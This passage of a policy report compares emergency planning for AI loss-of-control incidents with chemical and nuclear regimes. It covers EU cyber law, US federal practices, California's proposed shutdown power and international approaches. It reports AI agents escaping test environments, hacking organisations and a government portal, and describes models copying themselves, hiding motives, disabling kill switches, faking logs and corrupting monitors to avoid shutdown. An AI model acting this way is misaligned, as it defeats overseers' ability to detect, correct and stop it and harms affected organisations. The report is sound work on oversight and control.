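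Article 9 sets out the public authorities' duties. Each member state must name an authority to manage large cyber crises and must adopt a national response plan. The plan must set out who does what, how information is exchanged, which public and private bodies take part, and what training and exercises the country will hold. Unlike a Seveso external plan, it covers the whole country rather than a particular company, so it may be too general to help the users of any one service.

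Organisations also give the authorities less information for emergency planning than a chemical plant does. They must register their contact details, internet addresses, sector and the countries they serve, but they do not have to list who would be seriously affected if they failed.

The directive defines a large-scale incident as one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states. This definition fits shared software faults well. EU-CyCLONe, a network of national crisis authorities, shares information and coordinates the response, while a second network links the technical response teams. Neither network commands a country's response. Under the separate Cyber Solidarity Act, a country can also request help from a reserve of private incident responders, though a fault that hit most of the Union at once could exhaust the reserve.

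Little of this is a condition of permission to operate, and NIS2 does not require a company to have its emergency measures approved before it starts. Authorities can inspect essential entities at any time, but they generally act against important ones only after evidence of a breach. The maximum fine for an essential entity must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If other measures fail, authorities can have an essential entity's certificate or authorisation suspended until it complies, but this is little threat to a business that does not need one to operate. As under Seveso, companies can operate even if the national plan is missing.

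### How far countries have adopted and exercised it

EU member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the NIS2 directive into national law. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 that November, and in May 2025 it sent a further warning to 19 that had still not reported doing so in full. Germany's law took effect in December 2025 and Sweden's in January 2026, both more than a year late. Until a country has such a law, its regulators generally cannot enforce the directive's duties against private companies.

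In June 2024, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, ran an exercise called Cyber Europe, in which 30 national agencies and more than 1,000 experts dealt with simulated attacks on energy companies. The exercise took place before the deadline for transposing NIS2, so it tested working relationships more than the plans that NIS2 requires. Senior officials in EU-CyCLONe also hold their own regular exercise.

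The directive sets no interval for testing national plans, whereas Seveso requires tests every three years. States report on their plans to the Commission and EU-CyCLONe, but they may withhold details for national security and need not publish the plans. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many plans are untested, as they can for chemical sites.

### Reporting from the victim and from the maker

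Article 23 of NIS2 requires an organisation that has a significant incident to report it to its national response team or authority. For a cloud provider, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as significant. If a shared program fails in 1,000 organisations, the authorities may receive 1,000 reports of the symptoms but none from the company that knows the cause.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, fills part of that gap. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. This includes products they sold before that date. The timetables are similar:

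| Report | Significant incident under NIS2 | Exploited weakness under the Act | Severe incident under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | One month after the notification | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the notification |

The first two deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the problem. They suit an investigation that takes days, but a faulty update such as CrowdStrike's, withdrawn after 78 minutes, could do most of its damage before anyone had to report it. Both laws also provide for warning affected users, which may help them sooner than the official report does.

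A maker's report goes to a national response team and to ENISA through a shared platform. The team normally passes it on to other countries where the product is sold, but may delay this for security reasons. The delay can be justified because a description of an unrepaired weakness is useful to attackers. During the delay, however, a hospital's national authority may not yet know what the maker has reported.

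None of these reports is a condition of selling the product, and the Act's own provisions on fines do not apply until 11 December 2027. From that date, makers may place a product on the market only if it meets the Act's security requirements, and authorities can order a recall. Makers will have to provide security updates and generally let users postpone any that install automatically. The Act does not expressly require makers to show that they can withdraw a bad update quickly.

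## The AI developer's internal plan

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published what is so far the nearest thing to an official outline of an AI developer's internal plan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, worked on it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI.)

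Federal agencies wrote their recommended practices for frontier AI after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The practices therefore concentrate on training and testing. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, but a developer with paying customers still has to work out how to stop a model that people are using.

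### Deciding what counts as an emergency

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits their operator has set, either on the task or to keep humans in charge. An event can qualify without harming anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that was not a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

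By this definition, the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, would probably have been an incident. But the agencies do not define "significant", and they leave severity scores for future work, so for now each developer has to write its own scale. A cloud host that serves three developers may have to learn three scales, whereas a county official knows what a general emergency means at any American reactor.

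The word "uninstructed" also excludes agents that follow an attacker's instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page. There is some reason to focus on failures without an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95 percent were unintentional. But those incidents predate today's agents, which read a great deal of text written by strangers. When an agent sends data somewhere it should not, the staff on call can see that but cannot tell whether someone tricked it. The plan should therefore start from what staff can observe and leave the cause to the investigators.

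The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or show signs of tampering. Counting a broken monitor as a trigger makes sense for the same reason that a reactor's action levels should include the loss of important instruments. It matters more for AI because the monitors are often AI systems too. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on such systems to watch their test agents because there is too much data for people to sift. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against this reliance and recommend testing the monitors with both humans and AI before trusting them.

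### Stopping quickly and restarting slowly

The chlorine plant's supervisor can close a valve without asking anyone, and someone at an AI developer needs the same freedom to pause an agent. The agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks. This is sensible for restarts, but for pauses it could leave the agent running while staff try to reach the chief executive.

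Other parts of the guidance favour a faster stop. According to a summary in the National Law Review, developers should automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones, and should start or resume work only when leadership is satisfied with the risk. A plan can reconcile this with the rest of the guidance by letting an automatic control or the person on call stop an agent, but letting only senior managers restart it. Automatic controls are probably necessary in any case. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

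People will still need to make some decisions. Brennen, who works for the technology investor In-Q-Tel, recommends that a response policy name who decides during an incident and who is accountable for the response. The policy should also guide staff on when to watch an agent and when to intervene. Another hour of watching may reveal what the agent is trying to do and whether others are helping it, but the agent keeps working in the meantime. Developers therefore need to decide in advance which kinds of activity staff must stop immediately.

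Brennen also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan covers what to do with a system that has gone wrong until the cause is found, which can take weeks. A developer that has planned only for the first hour will face pressure to switch a profitable model back on before anyone understands the fault.

### What each lever reaches

Feldgoise and colleagues sort shutdown mechanisms by level, from the hardware and buildings that run a model up to the software through which it acts. At each level, whoever controls the mechanism can make the shutdown narrow or broad. The table builds on their examples and adds the likely side effects.

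| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | What else the broad action stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Block one customer's account | Withdraw the model from everyone | All the work that customers do with it |
| Harness (the software that gives a model its tools) | Remove one agent's tools | Block the harness for all users | Harmless agents in the middle of a task |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the links between many addresses | Unrelated services at those addresses |
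| Computers | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | Every other customer's work in the building |
| Electricity | Cut one site's grid supply | Cut a wider area's supply | Homes and hospitals, perhaps before the data centre |

If a criminal misuses a commercial model through an ordinary account, responders need only the narrow action at the top of the table. If an agent has left its test environment without the developer noticing, they may need several broad measures at once, and the people who control those measures may work for different companies.

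Cutting the power is one of the least reliable ways to stop a rogue AI agent. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, call a cut in grid power "at best a weak backstop". In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Responders would also have to find out where the agent was running. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies refused to act voluntarily, the realistic route to a power shutdown would be through the courts. The developer's own controls are much quicker, so a regulator has good reason to inspect them before an emergency.

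Stopping training does the public very little harm. A developer that saves copies of a model at regular intervals can resume from the last one and lose some computing time. Stopping a service is harder because it ends useful work along with the danger. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish report on the security company Check Point, lists a half-finished software migration, a customer's request and an unwritten report as examples of such work.

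Check Point argues that a kill switch should be a last resort, since people will find ways around a safeguard that keeps interrupting their work. It prefers to check each action against the agent's original task, block dangerous actions and offer a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, this approach stopped attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as with no safeguard. Check Point sells security products and ran the experiments in a research setting, but its argument fits the graded emergency classes used at reactors. It would still stop an agent immediately if an attacker had taken it over.

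A developer can limit a shutdown to the affected agents only if it can identify them. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that cannot establish the extent of an AI incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Good records therefore help a developer find the fault and keep customers' services running.

### Withdrawing an agent's access

Agents use passwords and digital keys to access other systems. If staff stop an agent but leave these credentials valid, another process may still be able to use them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar concern from the May workshop, where participants noted that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services.

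The practices call on developers to revoke the credentials an agent has used, rebuild the systems it compromised, and close any hidden channels or ways back in that it left. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, points out that the developer can revoke only the credentials under its own control. If an agent has obtained a key to a hospital's records, the hospital has to cancel that key, and it cannot do so until someone tells it.

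A drill can test all this cheaply. Tsipursky proposes one for broadband companies in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a supplier message and an account update that are waiting in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone else then checks, without relying on a dashboard indicator alone, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, any tasks the agent had handed to other agents ended, and the logs recorded it all.

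Testing one agent at a time is too easy, because many agents acted together against Hugging Face. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends running drills in which agents work as a team, and giving them no access to real systems until the organisation is sure that they will stop. The three federal agencies also ask developers to run drills of detection, response, recovery and reporting, but they do not specify how often, whereas the Seveso directive does.

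### The Medicare portal and the cost of a late call

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that delivers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, which TechRadar notes was 84 days after the access.

OpenAI learned of the incident in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened, and told the government 10 to 40 days later, depending on the exact day it found out. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, and a named person with a list of contacts and a deadline could have shortened the second. A strict reporting deadline does little about the first delay because the deadline normally runs from when the company discovers the incident.

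Late notice can also lead to the loss of evidence. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. One that does this and learns of a break-in after 84 days has six days left to save the records of the first day. A TechRadar article lists other long delays, including 72 days in which nobody detected a false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and about four months before Google confirmed that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

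Under the federal practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. The agencies also want channels through which outsiders who notice an agent first, as Hugging Face did, can report it to the developer.

A developer usually has no contract with a bystander like Services Australia, so it may have to find the right person to contact there during an incident. It can prepare much better for contacting its hosts and deployers. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. For the ambulance service that uses a model through a cloud host, the contracts could specify who calls whom, how soon, and whether the developer may contact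 the ambulance service directly.

### Keeping evidence and testing before a restart

Responders want to wipe an infected system that investigators want to keep. Under the practices, developers should therefore preserve what an investigation needs, including the model weights, the test environment, the logs, and records of any actions the controls rejected. Rejected actions can show what an agent was trying to do before it succeeded. The logs should have reliable timestamps and resist tampering, and agents should have no access to them.

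Investigators can often reproduce an ordinary software fault by running the program again. An AI model may respond differently to the same situation, so investigators may not be able to observe the behaviour a second time. The record is also enormous, and they may be tempted to have a model read it. According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend that humans verify the important facts and that any model used for cross-checking come from a different family. A model from the same family might share the fault, which would be a common-cause failure in the investigation itself.

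Before restarting, the developer should rebuild from copies it has verified, repair or report the weaknesses the agent used, and confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown controls work. It should then check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Management should record its decision to restart and the risk it has accepted.

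Replaying an incident is a good way to test whether the developer has fixed that problem, but it gives less assurance about different ones, for much the same reason that Japan's exercises before 2011 did not prepare officials for a tsunami. Outside testers who do not know the fix in detail can help, and the agencies recommend independent auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson object that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies do not use established security firms. Those firms know more about break-ins but probably less about how models reason, so a developer may need both kinds of tester.

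After an incident during training, a developer might train the model not to repeat the behaviour, but the model could instead learn to do the same thing less visibly. The agencies ask developers to design recovery so that it neither reinforces the unwanted behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Developers still have to find a method that does this, and a regulator would have trouble checking that it had worked.

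### What the law requires of developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

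The framework must cover how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, so California requires a plan of a kind. But the developer does not have to show the state that the plan works, and may train and release models without the state's approval. Large developers that fail to publish the documents, misstate their compliance or fail to report an incident face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

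All developers covered by the Act must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act defines these incidents much more narrowly than the federal agencies define control incidents. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert safety controls, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An agent that entered a government portal and hurt nobody might not meet any of these criteria, and a report to California would not have warned Australia anyway.

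New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. Large developers must publish their safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Registration of developers begins in November 2026. It gives the state a list of developers, which an emergency planner would need, but does not require the state to judge whether a developer could stop its model. Illinois SB 315, which also concerns developers of advanced models, does not appear to be a licensing law either.

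In the European Union, the AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, test the models, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Developers that sign it write a safety framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office, and report on each model when they put it on the market. Their first report of a serious incident is due within 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days if it causes a death, and 15 days if it causes other serious harm.

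European law gives the regulator more information than California's does, but it does not require developers to rehearse a shutdown before they release a model. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This is fairly close to the Seveso arrangement and has the same weakness, since the regulator has to justify the order while the model is already running.

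Nobody yet licenses advanced models the way the NRC licenses reactors, though China comes closest. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, companies there must complete a security assessment and register the service. The assessment deals largely with training data and forbidden content, and does not require a tested plan for responding to a loss of control over the model.

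Bills before Congress would go further than existing American laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* explains. Developers would need a capability rather than a document, but regulators would still need a way to test it, because a developer could truthfully claim to have a switch even if it took two days to work.

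### When a deployer suddenly loses its model

A deployer can lose access to a model when the developer finds a fault, the host fails or an official orders a shutdown. It may get no warning, since a developer that believes its model is dangerous should not wait for every customer to prepare. McEachran (2026) concludes in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that organisations must plan for such a shutdown.

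Suppose the ambulance service receives 120 calls an hour, and each takes a call handler three minutes with the model's help and five without it. The service needs at least six handlers on an ordinary night and ten when the model stops. Its continuity plan has to specify where the other four will come from, and they need recent practice in sorting calls by hand. A printed set of questions will not be enough if the service has spent years hiring people who have only worked with the model.

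A second model can help only if it does not stop for the same reason as the first. Two models from one developer may share a fault, and the federal practices call for pausing similar agents after an incident. Models from different developers may still run in the same data centre. The deployer also has to test the replacement in advance, because a model that sorts calls slightly differently could send ambulances to the wrong patients first.

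When an agent stops, a person also has to find and complete its unfinished tasks, such as sending an ambulance after the agent has booked the hospital bed. A TechRadar article recommends that deployers keep a list of every agent they use, with its owner, its model and what it can access. A manager can use the same list to see where to look for interrupted work. A deployer should also know whether it or its supplier has the authority to stop an agent inside a purchased product. IT Brew raises this question but doesn't find a settled answer.

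These arrangements also matter to the developer's plan. If stopping a model would leave an ambulance service unable to sort its calls, the person on call at the developer has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, while an agent doing harm elsewhere keeps running. Before agreeing to supply customers in essential services, a developer could ask them to rehearse working for an hour without the model.

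## The public authority's plan for an AI emergency

If a developer keeps a model running because an ambulance service depends on it, the model may do harm elsewhere. At some point, the decision about whether to shut it down should pass to an official who answers to the public. The external plan for a chlorine leak names that official and sets out what they may order. Most governments have not settled who would declare an AI emergency, on what evidence and with which powers, or who would keep essential services working while a model is off.

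Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2025, found that governments had no common framework for analysing or responding to loss of control over AI. There was no consensus on which abilities could lead to it or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. They recommended that governments agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, track computing resources, consider requiring incident reports, and protect employees who raise concerns. California has since published proposals on several of these points and on the power to order a shutdown.

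### What California has proposed

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. He gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' offices
- having those organisations check the safety documents that developers file
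- requiring a "kill switch" for advanced models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of reportable incidents to cover more losses of control.

Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that contained some of these measures, including the kill switch, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

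The agency's answer was a set of recommendations called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) explains, the agency consulted four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. Two press accounts, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, between them describe how the shutdown power would work:

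1. The developer contains the problem, using procedures it has prepared with its cloud hosts for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access.
2. If the developer cannot or will not act, state officials may order a shutdown. They need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.
3. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but must obey in the meantime.
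4. Officials must choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed.
5. Cal OES investigates afterwards and updates the state's safety guidance.

The third step matters most for speed. As under the Seveso directive, the authority would have to justify stopping something already running, but it could give its reasons after the model had stopped. The fourth step is meant to protect customers. If one customer's agent is causing the damage, officials should have that account blocked and leave the ambulance service's access in place. To choose the right measure, they would need to know what each one would affect, and in the first hour they would probably have to rely on the developer for that information.

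Cal OES may not be the best investigator, because its staff would partly be judging their own work if they had advised on the order. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion at West, by contrast does not regulate the plants it investigates.

All of this is advice to the legislature. California has no such shutdown power now, and legislators could propose bills from 7 December. CalMatters reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". The outside checks would take longer, because under the executive order the agency has until 1 May 2027 just to publish the application criteria for verification organisations. For now the state mostly acts after an incident. In the week of the recommendations, its attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks that the company's agents had carried out.

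Congress has been slower. Members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, the same week OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. The article adds that models may resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have already caught models trying all three. A successful test on a cooperative model would therefore be little evidence that the switch works in the case the bill is meant for. To address this, California's recommendations call for independent bodies to check periodically that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

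### Whether the power would have helped in July 2026

If California's shutdown power had been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no official could have known whom to order to shut down until OpenAI's investigators linked the attack to the company's agents on 19 and 20 July. By then OpenAI was stopping the tests, so the state could only have ordered the company to do what it was already doing.

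The recommended 48-hour limit for incident reports might have helped more. Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. If California had counted this as a reportable incident and staff had discovered it on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July under the state's present 15-day limit. Under the 48-hour limit, it would have been due on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

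An official at Cal OES would still have had to recognize what the report meant, which OpenAI's own leaders had failed to do. A hijacked internal service is also not obviously an imminent catastrophe, so the state might have been able to ask questions but not to stop the tests. The state could handle such near misses better with a smaller power, such as requiring a pause of a day or two while an outside examiner reads the logs.

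### How firm the evidence must be

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, fears that state governors could use emergency powers too readily when the public is alarmed about AI, and make sweeping and perhaps irreversible changes. Legislators wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but often defined a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

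The Covid-19 pandemic gives this argument some support. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers. Cato would rather set the limits before the first AI emergency. It proposes that:

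- a declaration should rest on objective, verifiable findings, perhaps by a technical body independent of the company involved. AI-caused disruption of the power grid could count, but public anxiety or an unchecked warning from inside a laboratory should not be enough.
- a declaration should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- even a ratified declaration should expire after a fixed time, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
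- the law should list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

The time limits seem to have few drawbacks. A governor can still act in the first hours, and the legislature has time to vote if a model must stay off for more than two weeks. California's recommendations already address part of Cato's argument because they describe a power that covers only AI models, with a court able to review each order. But they tie the end of an order to the danger, so an official reluctant to take the blame for lifting it too soon could let it run for months unless a fixed expiry date forced a decision.

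Objective triggers are harder to write. A list can include only events its drafters thought of, and few people before this summer would have listed a thousand test agents organising themselves on a message board. A trigger can also come too late to prevent harm, as it would if officials had to wait until an AI system had disrupted the power grid. Reactor operators avoid this by basing many of their action levels on conditions inside the plant, such as rising pressure. An AI law could likewise use early events that are easy to verify, such as an agent that keeps working after a stop command or holds passwords that nobody gave it. For events not on the list, legislators could let officials issue an order that expires within a few days unless an independent body supports it.

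Independent findings also take time. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the July attack in late August, about six weeks later. An examiner who already worked on site could report much sooner, but might come to depend on the company's goodwill. According to CalMatters, METR employee Rif Saurous told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. California's advisers suggest that the state could license auditors, assign evaluations to them itself, and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence.

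### Whether an order would stop the system

Colgan and colleagues, in a paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concluded in October that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They also criticized current proposals for covering who should decide to stop a system but neglecting how to carry out that decision.

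They place a power cut last in a series of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who must act | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Cut its network links and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
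| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems |
| Force others to cut the network links | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data centre operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
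| Cut the grid supply | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

The Brown paper describes a hypothetical case in which all of these could matter at once. A mid-sized company licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the computers it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creates new accounts for itself and starts extracting payments. It also feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

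A California-style order to the developer would achieve nothing here, because the developer cannot shut the agent down. The company that runs the agent could, but it could also contest the order in good faith on the basis of its logs. The data centre operator could disconnect the machines, but only if officials knew which data centre to call and had the power to order the disconnection. Under the recommendations, as the press describes them, developers would make arrangements with their cloud hosts. A shutdown law should probably also bind hosts and deployers directly.

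The authority may take longer to find the building where a dangerous AI system is running than to persuade its owner to cooperate. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the places that could run such a system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have trained it. A register of the largest training centres would miss many of them. Deployers and hosts could record where each advanced model runs, much as upper-tier chemical sites keep an inventory, but that record would not include copies an agent had made of itself.

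Backup power is the more predictable obstacle. Data centres commonly keep enough diesel to run their generators for a day or more, so cutting the grid supply would black out the surrounding neighbourhood but do little to the data centre for the first day. Officials would have to send someone to the building to stop the generators, and anyone who could get inside could disconnect the right computers instead.

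The legal steps also take time. The attack on Hugging Face spread across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a hearing the next morning would have been too late. California's plan to make the order binding before a court hearing would remove much of this delay for orders to the developer, but it would not by itself settle who may order an electricity company or an internet carrier to act.

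The Brown paper also warns against treating the failures as independent. Suppose officials count on four safeguards, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. But a capable system that wanted to keep running would try to defeat all of them, for instance by deceiving the developer's staff and corrupting the monitors that everyone else relies on. This would be another common-cause failure, but a deliberate one, and the chance that all four safeguards fail could be close to the chance that one does.

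Colgan and colleagues think an electrical shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable computers. Some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and one that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it would keep running. A public plan should therefore treat a shutdown as one limited tool.

### Matching the response to the kind of incident

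Gruetzemacher argues that the right response depends on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental loss of control, the system isn't resisting them. For example, many trading agents might react to one another so quickly that they drain a market of money before a person can step in. Disconnecting the agents from one another ends the problem, so he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges or the rapid shutdown of a reactor. In the adversarial case, the system adapts to what responders do, and he recommends deliberate, authorised steps of increasing severity.

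He combines the two kinds of response with three classes of severity:

| Class | Accidental: automatic circuit-breakers | Adversarial: escalating measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the target, using other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying access to computers, a coordinated international response |
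| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse |

Circuit-breakers are easier to adopt than the escalating measures. Engineers can design and test them in advance, and they carry little political risk because nobody has to accuse a particular system of hostility. The escalating measures need national security authorisation and could themselves cause great harm, so officials should need much stronger evidence before using them.

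Officials may not know at first which kind of incident they face. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without instructions, which fits Gruetzemacher's description of an accident, but they also bypassed the limits that OpenAI had set, as an adversary would. It is sensible to start with a measure from the lowest class that does some good in both cases, such as isolating the agents. Gruetzemacher's framework is meant for catastrophes, and it leaves out detection and verification, which caused most of the delay in July.

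Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralising the threat. A contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices, or might persuade someone to let it out. If officials then restore the network, the emergency could start again. This complicates California's rule that an order ends when the imminent danger has passed. An agent that has stopped acting may look harmless, so before lifting an order, officials should ask what the developer has done to find copies and cancel stolen passwords.

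### Keeping essential services running

When the state stops a model, it becomes partly responsible for the services that stop with it. A continuity plan that works when one deployer loses the model can fail when many lose it at once. An ambulance service that needs six call handlers with the model and ten without it might borrow four from a neighbour. If 50 services used the same model, they would need 200 extra handlers within the hour, and none of them would have anyone to lend.

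Only a public body is likely to see in advance which services would fail together if an AI model were stopped. It would have to ask ambulance services, hospitals and water companies which models they rely on, directly or through a supplier, and count how many depend on the same one. The results would show which services need a day's stock of paper forms or a different model in reserve. They would also help officials choose the least restrictive measure. For example, letting ambulance services use the model for another hour, with a person checking each answer, might be safer than stopping it immediately.

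Cal OES has started some related work. In an August announcement, the Governor of California (2026) described a programme to help state agencies, local governments and infrastructure companies detect and respond to cyber incidents. Its director said that attacks can disrupt water, power, transport and emergency communications. An AI emergency plan should cover these services too, but the programme is meant to keep intruders out, and a water company with perfect security can still fail when the state switches off a model it depends on.

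Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations also make officials more likely to authorise a shutdown in time, because they expect the harm to be manageable. He applies this to extreme measures such as cutting power, and gives priority to food, medicines and spare electricity supply. The same reasoning holds on a smaller scale. An official who knows that every ambulance service rehearsed without the model last month can sign the shutdown order with much less hesitation. He also suggests that good preparation could deter a scheming AI system by making its success less certain. That is speculative, but the preparations would be useful even if it is wrong.

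### China, the European Union and Australia

China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among the risks authorities should monitor, and technical guidance from the same year covers how providers of generative AI services should grade and handle security incidents. Chinese emergency rules generally sort events by severity, and the grade helps determine which level of government leads the response. An official facing an AI incident would therefore have a chain of command to follow, which California's officials would still have to create. But a provincial official could not learn from a general emergency plan how to stop a particular model, and the guidance for providers covers much more than loss of control, including harmful content and leaked data.

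The European Union's strength is gathering evidence. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model itself. It can use its findings to support a request that the provider restrict or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

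This procedure suits a model that proves too dangerous to sell better than it suits an emergency, because the Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and a fine arrives long after the event. The Act applies mainly to models on the European market. It might not cover an unreleased research model at all, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, although such a model's agents could do damage in Europe. National cyber crisis authorities in the EU would probably lead the response to that damage, but they would have no power over an American developer.

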